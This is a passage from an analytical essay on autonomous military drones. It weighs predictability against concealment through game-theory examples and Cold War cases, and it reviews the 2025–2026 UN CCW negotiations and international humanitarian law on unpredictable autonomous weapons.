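RAND's ratings are expert judgments based on limited public information about how Russia and China assess American forces. It rated irregular deployments low partly because both countries could probably detect large movements in advance. It rated openly showing several ways to fight higher because the adversary then has to prepare for all of them, which costs more or leaves it weaker against each.

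The coastal state could do this more easily than the US Navy, because drones have no crews whose families would be affected by unpredictable schedules, and a program can pick each drone's route at random every evening. The state could show in exercises that its drones can attack from the north, the south or the open sea, and keep secret only which direction they will use on a given night. It would then depend less on a wartime mode that the opposing navy might discover.

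### Why a strong state might choose to look weak

A state that can show its strength may still prefer not to. According to *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009), a strong state wants to look strong while bargaining, because an opponent that expects to do badly in a war will concede more. But if the two states end up fighting, the strong one gains from having looked weak, because its opponent will have prepared less.

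In Slantchev's model, a state that knows its own strength makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. Its opponent doesn't know how strong the state is and can accept the demand or fight. If it fights, it can pay to mobilise extra forces, which is worthwhile only against a strong state.

As an invented example, suppose the coastal state and the navy's government dispute a fishing ground worth 100 to whoever gets it. A war costs each side 5, and mobilising costs the navy another 15. A strong coastal state wins 90% of the time if the navy doesn't mobilise and 60% if it does. For a weak state, the figures are 20% and 10%. Mobilising therefore gains the navy 30 against a strong state and 10 against a weak one. If the navy believes the state is strong with probability *q*, mobilising gains it 30*q* + 10(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than the 15 it costs when *q* is above 25%.

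A large demand reveals that the state is strong, so a navy that rejects it will mobilise. A smaller demand leaves the navy unsure. In one equilibrium of the model, the strong state faces this choice:

| | Demands 80 | Demands 42.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the navy fights | 82% | 40% |
| State's payoff if the navy fights | 55 (navy mobilised) | 85 (navy not mobilised) |
| State's payoff if the navy gives way | 80 | 42.5 |
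| State's average payoff | 59.5 | 59.5 |

The strong state does equally well with either demand, so it is willing to mix the two. A weak state always makes the smaller demand, because the larger one would probably lead to a war against a mobilised navy. If the navy initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the state is strong, the strong state hides its strength half the time by making the smaller demand. After seeing a smaller demand, the navy lowers its estimate to 25%, which is just low enough that the navy does not mobilise.

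When the strong state hides its strength, it gives up the chance of a much better deal but gets a 40% chance of fighting an unprepared navy, which it prefers to having its small demand accepted. So when a state passes up a chance to show strength, the navy cannot conclude that it is weak. Likewise, a dull, easily understood drone patrol is poor evidence that the drones would be easy to beat in a war.

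In the model, the more mobilising would help the navy, the more valuable surprise is to the strong state, but the less often the strong state hides its strength. If mobilising cut the strong state's chance of winning to 50% instead of 60%, the navy would mobilise on a weaker suspicion, and the strong state would hide its strength only 30% of the time. Likewise, a navy that knows how much a wartime mode could hurt it may prepare for one without any sign that the mode exists.

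Slantchev's historical case is China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American leaders deciding whether to advance into North Korea looked for signs that China would intervene. They saw propaganda, somewhat contradictory messages through a diplomatic channel they distrusted, and a token force of "volunteers". In late November, American commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops faced more than 440,000 from the United Nations. General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive on 24 November to end the war by Christmas.

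China had in fact moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, and they defeated the offensive. They had hidden by day, and any who had to march in daylight had orders to stand still when an aircraft appeared. Officers could shoot anyone who disobeyed. Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, because an open deployment might have persuaded the Americans to stop. Slantchev argues that American air power could have destroyed the Chinese forces before they fought, so revealing them would have made a war much harder to win if deterrence failed.

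The case fits the model but does not prove that Mao Zedong reasoned this way. Slantchev allows that by November, China may have been unable to deter the United States without open Soviet support. If so, China lost little by hiding its forces. Some other scholars believe that China's threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, while others believe that China wanted to fight.

Hiding an army took strict discipline from 300,000 people. A state could hide a drone's wartime mode by leaving it switched off, so it would probably be more tempted to hide it.

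### Which secrets states reveal

A tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a method of disabling missiles through a flaw in their software may stop working once the enemy knows about the flaw. Green and Long (2017) call such methods clandestine capabilities in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. A state cannot deter anyone with a capability it keeps hidden. If it only announces the capability, an opponent may not believe it, and a demonstration may teach the opponent how to defeat the capability.

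Earlier scholars mostly thought that states had little reason to reveal such secrets. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a long peacetime rivalry can make it worthwhile. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace it and if the opponent would be slow to counter it. Their 2017 article gives cases from the Cold War:

- In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring told the Soviets, who developed countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even some of the ability.
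- In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily, so the Americans kept quiet.
- In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted their radio calls. It had other ways to listen, and it expected the Soviet air defence forces to resist changing their procedures. Revealing the intercepts exposed Soviet lies about the incident.

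The United States may also have found a middle course with stealth aircraft. In the 1980s it let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while apparently feeding them false details about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. Much of this account depends on allegations about secret programmes, and nobody knows whether the deception deterred anything.

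The longer study covers Cold War submarine hunting in detail and, according to its abstract, the case confirms the predictions. But this is only one rivalry, and a state deciding today has to guess how fast its opponent will respond.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state can reveal part of a capability while concealing the rest. A navy can show that it can hit ships from a certain distance without disclosing how its missiles find them. Green and Long's stealth case supports him. In *Correspondence* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog raise a different concern, that a technology may spread to other countries (technological diffusion). If a coastal state demonstrated a new drone tactic, a third country might later use it against that state.

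Hiding weapons can also be politically dangerous. Mahnken warns in *Selective Disclosure* that rivals who discount secret American weapons may become overconfident and use force. Revealing a weapon, by contrast, can draw a rival into a costly response. An article in War on the Rocks gives the example of American bombers, which exploited the Soviet military's heavy emphasis on air defence.

By Green and Long's test, the coastal state should hide a wartime radio frequency that the navy could jam after an easy adjustment. The state could safely reveal that its drones' routes are random, because the navy gains little from knowing the odds of each route.

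### When hiding starts to pay

These incentives change as war becomes more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the coastal state gains 1 from having readable drones if peace lasts, because patrols cause fewer alarms, and loses 10 if war breaks out, because the navy knows how to beat them. If the chance of war is *p*, the expected gain from being readable is (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*. This is positive only while *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%.

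Being readable is worth 0.89 in a quiet year with a 1% chance of war, but −1.2 in a crisis with a 20% chance. The state therefore has the strongest reason to hide its drones' behaviour when the radar crew most needs to understand it.

The navy can make the same calculation for its own drones. Suppose both sides put the chance of war at 7%, and either would raise its estimate by four points if it saw the other hide its drones' behaviour. If one side hides its drones' behaviour first, perhaps because of a false report, the other's estimate rises to 11% and it does the same.

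States may become less secretive in a crisis. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, gives three reasons a state might reveal a secret capability: to avoid direct military action, reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or make up for weakness on the battlefield. A state that thinks its rival is about to attack out of overconfidence may have to reveal a capability it has kept secret.

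The sum also treats the chance of war as fixed, when readable drones might make war less likely. Suppose a war costs the state 100 in addition to the 10 it loses by being readable. If the chance of war is *d* with hidden behaviour and *r* with readable behaviour, the benefit of being readable is 1 − 11*r* + 100(*d* − *r*). Setting this to zero gives the highest value of *r* at which being readable still pays:

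| Chance of war if the state hides | Being readable pays if the chance is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 45.9% |

In a crisis with a 20% chance of war, making the drones readable would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by slightly more than one percentage point. That low threshold greatly weakens the case for hiding how they behave. But nobody has measured how readable drones affect the chance of war. They could even raise it, because a navy that knows how to destroy the drones may be more willing to start a war.

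### What happens when the state switches

The state could try to get both benefits by keeping its drones readable until the chance of war reaches 9%, then switching to a wartime mode. How the navy responds depends on whether it can see the switch.

Suppose the navy can tell when the drones switch to wartime behavior, because they leave their usual bases and change their radio signals. Before the switch, the navy thinks there is a 5% chance that the state is about to attack. It believes a state planning an attack would switch 90% of the time, and a state that was only worried would switch 10% of the time. When the drones switch, the navy's estimate rises to about 32%.

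The navy also has a reason to strike quickly. If it could destroy 60 of the state's 100 drones while they followed familiar patterns, but only 30 once they had switched to unfamiliar ones, it would want to attack before the switch was complete. Meyerle and MacSleyne warned of a similar danger in America's irregular deployments, because Russian or Chinese forces taken by surprise might "jump the gun". A software command could switch every drone within seconds, before the navy could strike, but the two governments would then have no time to speak by phone.

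The state could make the switch less alarming by practising it often. If a merely worried state switched half the time rather than 10% of the time, the navy's estimate would rise only to about 9%. But each practice would let the navy record the wartime mode.

A hidden switch avoids that warning but makes the peacetime record less useful. Suppose the radar crew knows from long observation that the drone, in its ordinary mode, crosses the boundary on only one night in a thousand. If the crew thinks there is a 20% chance that the drone is in an unknown mode tonight, and a 50% chance that such a mode would send it across, the crew should put the chance of a crossing at about 10%. Ten more years of quiet nights in the ordinary mode would barely change that estimate, because almost all of the 10% comes from the unknown mode.

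A state without a wartime mode faces the same suspicion because it cannot easily prove that it has none. A hidden switch also fails as a threat because an opponent may not notice it, just as a real opponent might have missed the changed autonomy settings in RAND's wargame.

### Keeping some limits in every mode

The state could promise that certain limits will hold in every mode and let only tactics change. The SA-20 that may have confused the F-35 suggests this is possible, because a military can disguise a system's transmissions without changing its purpose.

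The promise is most believable for limits that would barely weaken a state in war. A state at war would probably drop the two-kilometre rule on the first night, but it would lose much less by promising that its drones will never attack hospital ships and will stop attacking when a ceasefire begins. The ceasefire promise would have prevented the disaster in Leys's scenario, in which an American submersible sank a Chinese cruiser after a ceasefire. The drones would need a way to stop without a radio link, such as an attack order that expires after 48 hours unless the commander renews it. The opposing navy could jam the renewal, so the state would have to accept losing the use of some drones.

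These lasting limits would not reassure the crew about an attack tonight, because the promises that matter most in a crisis are the ones that would lapse once war began. The state could instead announce in advance when it would switch modes, for example by saying that the two-kilometre rule holds until someone fires on its forces or until it gives 24 hours' notice. The notice need not describe the new tactics. A state planning a surprise attack would ignore the rule, but an honest state could change modes in a crisis without the navy having to guess why.

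A day's notice would also give the navy a day to strike first or move its ships. The state might accept this if its drones were spread over many bases and hard to destroy in one attack. If they all sat on one airfield, giving notice would be foolish, and the navy would know that.

The state could also switch by region, keeping its drones readable near the disputed boundary and testing other tactics on a distant coast. The crew would then face fewer surprises where a mistake is most dangerous. But an opponent can send ships to watch the tests or buy information from someone who was there. According to CIMSEC, a maritime security website, China is probably learning from American warships' use of their most advanced missile defences in the Red Sea, and is probably also targeting the process that sends updates to those ships, which might reveal new behaviour before anyone uses it.

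Moving drones between regions would itself be a signal. If the distant drones used wartime tactics and twenty of them flew to the boundary, the navy would get the same warning as from any visible switch.

### Changes that nobody intended

A drone may behave differently in war even if its commander never changes its mode. Wartime seas may look different from the pictures used to train its recognition program, with smoke, jamming, decoys and damaged ships, and most fishing boats still in port.

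The program described earlier misidentified 1% of easy boats and half of hard ones. When one boat in ten was hard, it was wrong 5.9% of the time. If seven in ten are hard in war, it will be wrong about 35% of the time (0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 50%). A software fingerprint would not reveal this increase, because the software would be the same.

Wartime modes make this worse because both sides use them. If the navy saves its unusual radar signals for war, the coastal state cannot train its drone on them in peacetime. The F-35's failure to identify the SA-20 shows how this can happen, although the jet's recognition system may work very differently from a drone's. The commander's own hidden mode is also a problem because, as Holmes points out, a weapon may perform badly or not work at all if nobody has practised using it under realistic conditions. Defense News reports that F-35 pilots wanted more simulators,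 partly to practise moves they would rather not show in the open. Practising in a simulator can keep a tactic secret, but the simulator's designers still have to guess what the enemy is hiding.

People could correct the F-35's mistake because the jet flagged an object it did not recognise and they knew from other intelligence what it was. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its commander cannot be corrected this way. Its designers could make it turn back whenever it meets something unfamiliar. That rule would be sensible in peacetime, but in war the navy could drive the drone away by showing it something strange. The commander would then be tempted to turn the rule off when the drone was most likely to meet things it had never seen.

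## Does the law require autonomous weapons to be predictable, and would that help the enemy?

A commander who turns that rule off may also have a legal problem. The law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), assumes that an attacker can foresee roughly what an attack will do. It does not assume that the enemy can foresee this too, or require a state to tell an opponent where its drones will go. But a state that obeys the law may still give the enemy some useful information.

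These rules govern armed conflict, so they barely apply to the peacetime patrols along the boundary. They matter most once the commander starts sending drones to attack.

### What an attacker has to foresee

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A civilian bus carrying soldiers to the front can qualify, but it stops qualifying when it goes back to carrying civilians. A commander who launches a drone at noon to hunt for such buses would have to know what they will be carrying if the drone strikes at two o'clock.

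The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both sides of that comparison are forecasts, and a commander who doesn't know where an autonomous weapon will strike can't estimate how many civilians will be nearby. The rule of precautions requires her to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. To choose the less harmful weapon, she needs some idea of what each would do.

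With an ordinary missile, the commander makes these judgments about one target at one time. With an autonomous weapon, she probably won't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when or where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, concludes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that before switching the weapon on, the commander must judge every strike it might make across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this.

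Limits on the weapon make that task manageable. Suppose 30 civilian boats an hour pass through the drone's area, and its recognition program has an independent 1% chance of mistaking each one for a warship. In four hours the drone will encounter 120 boats and have about a 70% chance of attacking at least one. In half an hour it will encounter 15, and the chance is about 14%. If it carries two missiles, it cannot attack more than two boats however long it stays. A smaller area or a narrower list of targets would reduce the risk further.

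### The Red Cross's proposed ban

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. The March 2026 version of its paper, *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, defines these as weapons whose functioning and effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a machine may not be able to tell a soldier who is putting down a rifle from one who is about to raise it. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed only under human supervision, in places without civilians, and with limits on their targets, duration, area and scale.

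The ICRC thinks that existing law already forbids many of the weapons in the first group. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC believes that a user who cannot understand or predict what a weapon will do is in effect firing without knowing what it will hit. It is especially worried about programs that keep learning after launch and about complex swarms, whose behaviour a commander might be able to predict only as a set of probabilities.

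According to the ICRC, a commander must also know how the weapon reacts to false signals, countermeasures and other deceptions. It compares this with a satellite-guided bomb, where an attacker cannot judge whether dropping the bomb is lawful without knowing what it does when the enemy interferes with its navigation. Suppose the opposing navy can make the coastal state's drone mistake a trawler for a warship. Attacking the trawler would waste a missile, and may also be unlawful if the commander could have discovered the weakness by testing.

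Distinction, proportionality and precautions are binding law, whereas the requirement to understand, predict and explain a weapon is the ICRC's reading of what they imply. The difference matters when a program is well tested but its workings are opaque. Suppose engineers know from 100,000 realistic tests that a program mistakes one trawler in a thousand for a warship, but cannot explain why. A commander could use that figure to estimate the harm to civilians, so an attack might be proportionate. Under the ICRC's wording, the weapon might still fail the requirement because nobody can explain its mistakes. The ICRC's concern is reasonable, because a commander who doesn't know why the program makes mistakes cannot be sure the rate will stay the same in a new place or against an enemy looking for its weaknesses.

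### The UN draft of December 2025

The UN expert group whose definition appeared at the start had provisionally agreed on a set of rules by December 2025. The draft from the GGE on LAWS did not use the ICRC's category of unpredictable weapons, but several of its provisions would have had much the same effect. For a drone that hunts warships off the enemy coast, the main ones work like this:

| Provision | What it would mean for the drone |
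|---|---|
| No use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack, as IHL requires in the circumstances | The commander may not launch it into a crowded harbour if she has no idea what it will hit there |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | It attacks only warships, for three hours, in a fixed box of sea, and at most twice |
| No significant change by the system to its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time | It cannot add oil tankers to its list of targets in mid-flight |
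| A way to deactivate it in time, or a mechanism that destroys or disables it | It ditches in the sea if it is still flying after three hours |
| Testing, guidance and training, so that people understand its capabilities and limitations | Its commander knows how often it confuses ferries with warships |

The first provision is a prohibition, while the others set out what states "should" do. The second requires that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the effects, so their foresight is what counts. A state would have to set a three-hour limit but would not have to tell the enemy about it.

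### The argument over four words

The December draft did not contain the words predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from a disarmament group, records that some participants wanted earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability put back. (CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts met.)

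By July 2026 all four ideas were in the text. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) confirms this and describes the paragraph as a way to implement the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. In August the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a stricter version. It dropped "adequately" before "predictable" and "reliable", and covered a weapon's effects as well as its operation.

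The delegations argued about his version on 2 September. The record is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software, so it is a better guide to the delegations' positions than to their exact words.

Pakistan gave the fullest defence. The draft already required people to judge from an attack's anticipated effects whether it would be lawful. They can do this only if they can anticipate the system's behaviour (predictability) and the system behaves that way consistently (reliability). Other paragraphs required states to hold individuals accountable and investigate violations. Pakistan argued that nobody could do either after an attack unless the designers had built in traceability and explainability.

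Russia objected that predictability, traceability and explainability had no clear meaning and that it did not know how anyone would apply them in practice. It offered to help define them but would not accept them without definitions. The United States had serious concerns about the subparagraph and proposed alternative text that kept only reliability, which states would assess through testing. It also objected to the opening of the same paragraph, because it thought IHL contained no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. Turkey accepted the general idea but wanted the word "adequately" restored, since nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a learning system or any other complex system.

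That afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript, Australia and Singapore also asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". The United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" were common technical terms with no distinct legal meaning, and suggested that "explainability" could cover what people usually mean by "traceability". Ukraine regarded predictability and reliability as common sense for any responsible user.

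Russia's point about definitions was fair but not a strong reason to delete the words, because the laws of war already depend on terms such as "excessive" and "feasible", which have no exact meaning either. The next day, a speaker from Nottingham University also proposed definitions of all four words, according to the United Nations transcript for 3 September. Predictability, for example, would mean being able to anticipate reliably what a system does under foreseeable conditions of use. By then the chair had circulated a new draft that kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected to the omission.

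The other three words were soon removed too. The experts' meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September with a report adopted by consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) notes that the final version refers to none of the four. It names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not attribute this deletion to either.

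The deletion probably affects a commander planning an attack less than an investigator examining it afterwards. The December draft did not contain the four words but still required the commander to anticipate an attack's effects. Presenting the adopted report at a meeting to prepare for the treaty's review conference, in den Bosch said that its measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But that requirement does not replace one to keep records from which an investigator could reconstruct why a drone attacked a trawler.

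The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the group of experts instead received a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and that states put off deciding whether it will be binding. According to Stop Killer Robots, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but decisions under the convention require consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough.

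Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both were gone. So as of December 2026, no treaty specifically requires autonomous weapons to be predictable, but the general rules on attacks still apply to them.

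### Two drones that choose at random

If the law requires a commander to foresee an attack's effects, she might worry that she can't leave anything to chance. The December draft is a useful test of this concern, although the experts changed it before they finished and it never became law.

In the fuel depot example, the commander chooses the target and the drone chooses only its route, picking the northern or southern one at random. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself. On that view, the rules for autonomous weapons would not apply to this drone, though the ordinary rules on attacks would.

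A drone that also chose its own targets would fall under the draft, but taking a random route would still be unlikely to violate it. The commander has approved both routes in advance, so the drone doesn't change its mission parameters when it picks one at random. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey similarly said on 4 September that it understood the paragraph in the final report as allowing a weapon to act autonomously, including in navigation, within parameters that a person had already authorised. That is one state's interpretation, but it fits the wording of the December draft.

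Each option in the draw still has to be lawful on its own. Suppose the drone reaches the depot at one of four times, with equal odds. The commander expects one civilian death at each of the three night-time slots and nine at noon, when the depot is full of workers. If she judges that more than four deaths would be excessive, the noon attack would be excessive even though the average, three, is below her limit. By the ICRC's reasoning, she has to judge every possible strike, so she must take noon out of the draw. She could instead check the result before take-off and cancel a noon attack, but the effect on the odds would be similar, because the drone would still never attack at noon.

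Now suppose that the drone chooses its target at random from five enemy radar stations, each of which the commander has identified and checked. This is probably lawful if an attack on any of the five would be lawful. The drone might not count as autonomous. On 4 September the chair distinguished a group of targets that the attackers had identified themselves from a class of targets within which the weapon makes its own choice. In his account, only a weapon that chooses within a class clearly falls within the definition.

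But there is a complication that does not arise in the same way with routes. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, deals with cases in which an attacker could get a similar military advantage from any of several targets. The attacker must then choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. If four of the radars stand on empty headlands and the fifth is next to a village, the commander should leave the fifth out. Suppose the enemy can defend one radar and always shoots down a drone that attacks it. Leaving out the fifth raises the chance of losing the drone from 20% to 25%. She might argue that keeping all five in the draw is itself a military advantage, because it forces the enemy to spread its defences. That would be a weak reason to bomb a radar next to a village when four others were available. (The United States and Turkey have not joined this treaty, and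 Turkey told the experts that its obligations might therefore differ.)

The third case is a drone that picks at random among all the warships it finds in a set area of sea. It is clearly an autonomous weapon, but randomness adds little to the legal problem. Even if the drone attacked the first warship it found, the commander would not know in advance which one that would be, so she would have to assess the same possible attacks. The main legal question is whether everything that might trigger an attack is a lawful target. The ICRC considers warships relatively safe in this respect because they are military by nature and look different from most civilian ships. It is much more worried about weapons that search for ordinary trucks that soldiers have taken over, because fleeing civilians may be driving similar ones.

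The ICRC's doubts about swarms don't necessarily apply to these drones, even though a mixed strategy is also a set of probabilities. The commander wrote the list that the drone draws from, so she knows exactly what could come up. If a swarm's members react to one another in unforeseen ways, she may have a rough idea of the odds but no complete list of the outcomes.

A drone that learned during its mission would be harder to judge. If it found the southern route heavily guarded and began to fly north more often, it would still be choosing between the same two routes, so the change to its mission might not be "significant", a term the draft doesn't define. If the drone invented a third route over a city or added tankers to its targets, it would plainly have gone beyond what the commander approved.

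### Ruses and perfidy

The law also lets a commander deceive the enemy. Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. A random route is less deceptive than these. A military may also keep a wartime mode secret, or make a drone look like a different military aircraft on radar.

The treaty forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting him to rely on a legal protection. Pretending to surrender in order to shoot someone is the standard example. It would also be perfidy if the coastal state's drone transmitted a medical aircraft's identification signals so that the navy's gunners held their fire, and then killed them. The trick works only because the gunners obey the law, and after a few such attacks they would have reason to fire on real medical aircraft.

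Breaking a declared behaviour envelope, by contrast, usually isn't perfidy. Suppose the state has promised to keep its drones two kilometres from the boundary, then sends them across on the first night of a war. It has broken its promise and may have started an illegal war, but it probably hasn't committed perfidy, because the promise did not invite the navy to rely on any protection under the laws of war. The ban on perfidy therefore does little to make such declarations believable.

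The rule may also protect drones less than it protects people. Fighters on a boat who raised a white flag to lure in a crewed patrol ship and then killed its crew would break the law. If they used the same trick to shoot down an uncrewed drone, they would not have killed, injured or captured anyone, so the treaty's wording may not cover it. Other rules against misusing a white flag could still apply. If enemies used this trick often, a state would be tempted to make its drones ignore white flags, and those drones could then kill people who were really surrendering.

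### What the enemy could learn from lawful conduct

Even if a state publishes nothing, the enemy can use the law to predict some of its choices. The navy could have predicted from the depot's working hours that the commander would rule out attacking at noon. If it can guard the depot in only one of the slots, its chance of guessing correctly rises from one in four to one in three. The navy cannot legally keep workers at the depot as shields, because the law also forbids that, but it may well concentrate its defences at night.

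This is a disadvantage of obeying the law, but it comes from protecting civilians, not from a requirement of predictability. A state that gave up the noon attack would face the same disadvantage with a crewed bomber.

The log that a traceable drone keeps of what it saw and did could be a more specific problem. An enemy that recovered the wreck might learn a great deal from it, as Ukraine did from the minicomputer in Zaporizhzhia. Encrypting the log would reduce the risk, and so would sending it home before the attack, though a drone flying in radio silence to avoid jamming might not be able to send it.

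Governments have also worried about what they might have to disclose. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) blames this worry for the lack of agreement on AI in weapons. In Geneva, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations. The December draft had not called for either. It encouraged states to share how they conduct legal reviews, which check whether a new weapon is lawful, but only voluntarily and with regard to national security and commercial secrets. The United Kingdom thought such exchanges could build international confidence in these reviews.

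How much a state gives away depends on how much detail it publishes. If it published only its recognition program's overall error rate of 5.9%, the navy would learn that the program makes mistakes, which it could have guessed. If it published the results for each type of boat, the navy would know which boats to send. The state could instead publish how it tests, for instance that it uses many kinds of boats in fog, at night and under jamming, and keep the results to itself, but outsiders would then have to take its word that the drone had passed.

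Testing also connects predictability to the operator with predictability to the adversary, because a commander cannot foresee what her drone will do in a war without considering what the enemy will do to it. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires testing to ensure that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions from an operator. This is department policy, not a treaty, so the United States can change it without other countries' consent.

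The requirement is hard to meet if testers take it seriously. The repaired versions of KataGo withstood the attacks their designers knew about but lost to new ones, so passing a fixed list of known tricks would not show that a drone can cope with an adaptive enemy. The testers would need a team that studies the drone as an enemy would, looks for a reaction it can trigger, and tries again after each repair. A drone with randomised tactics might do better in such a test than one with fixed tactics, and its commander could then foresee the results of her attacks more accurately. The list of tricks that worked would be especially useful to an enemy who stole it.
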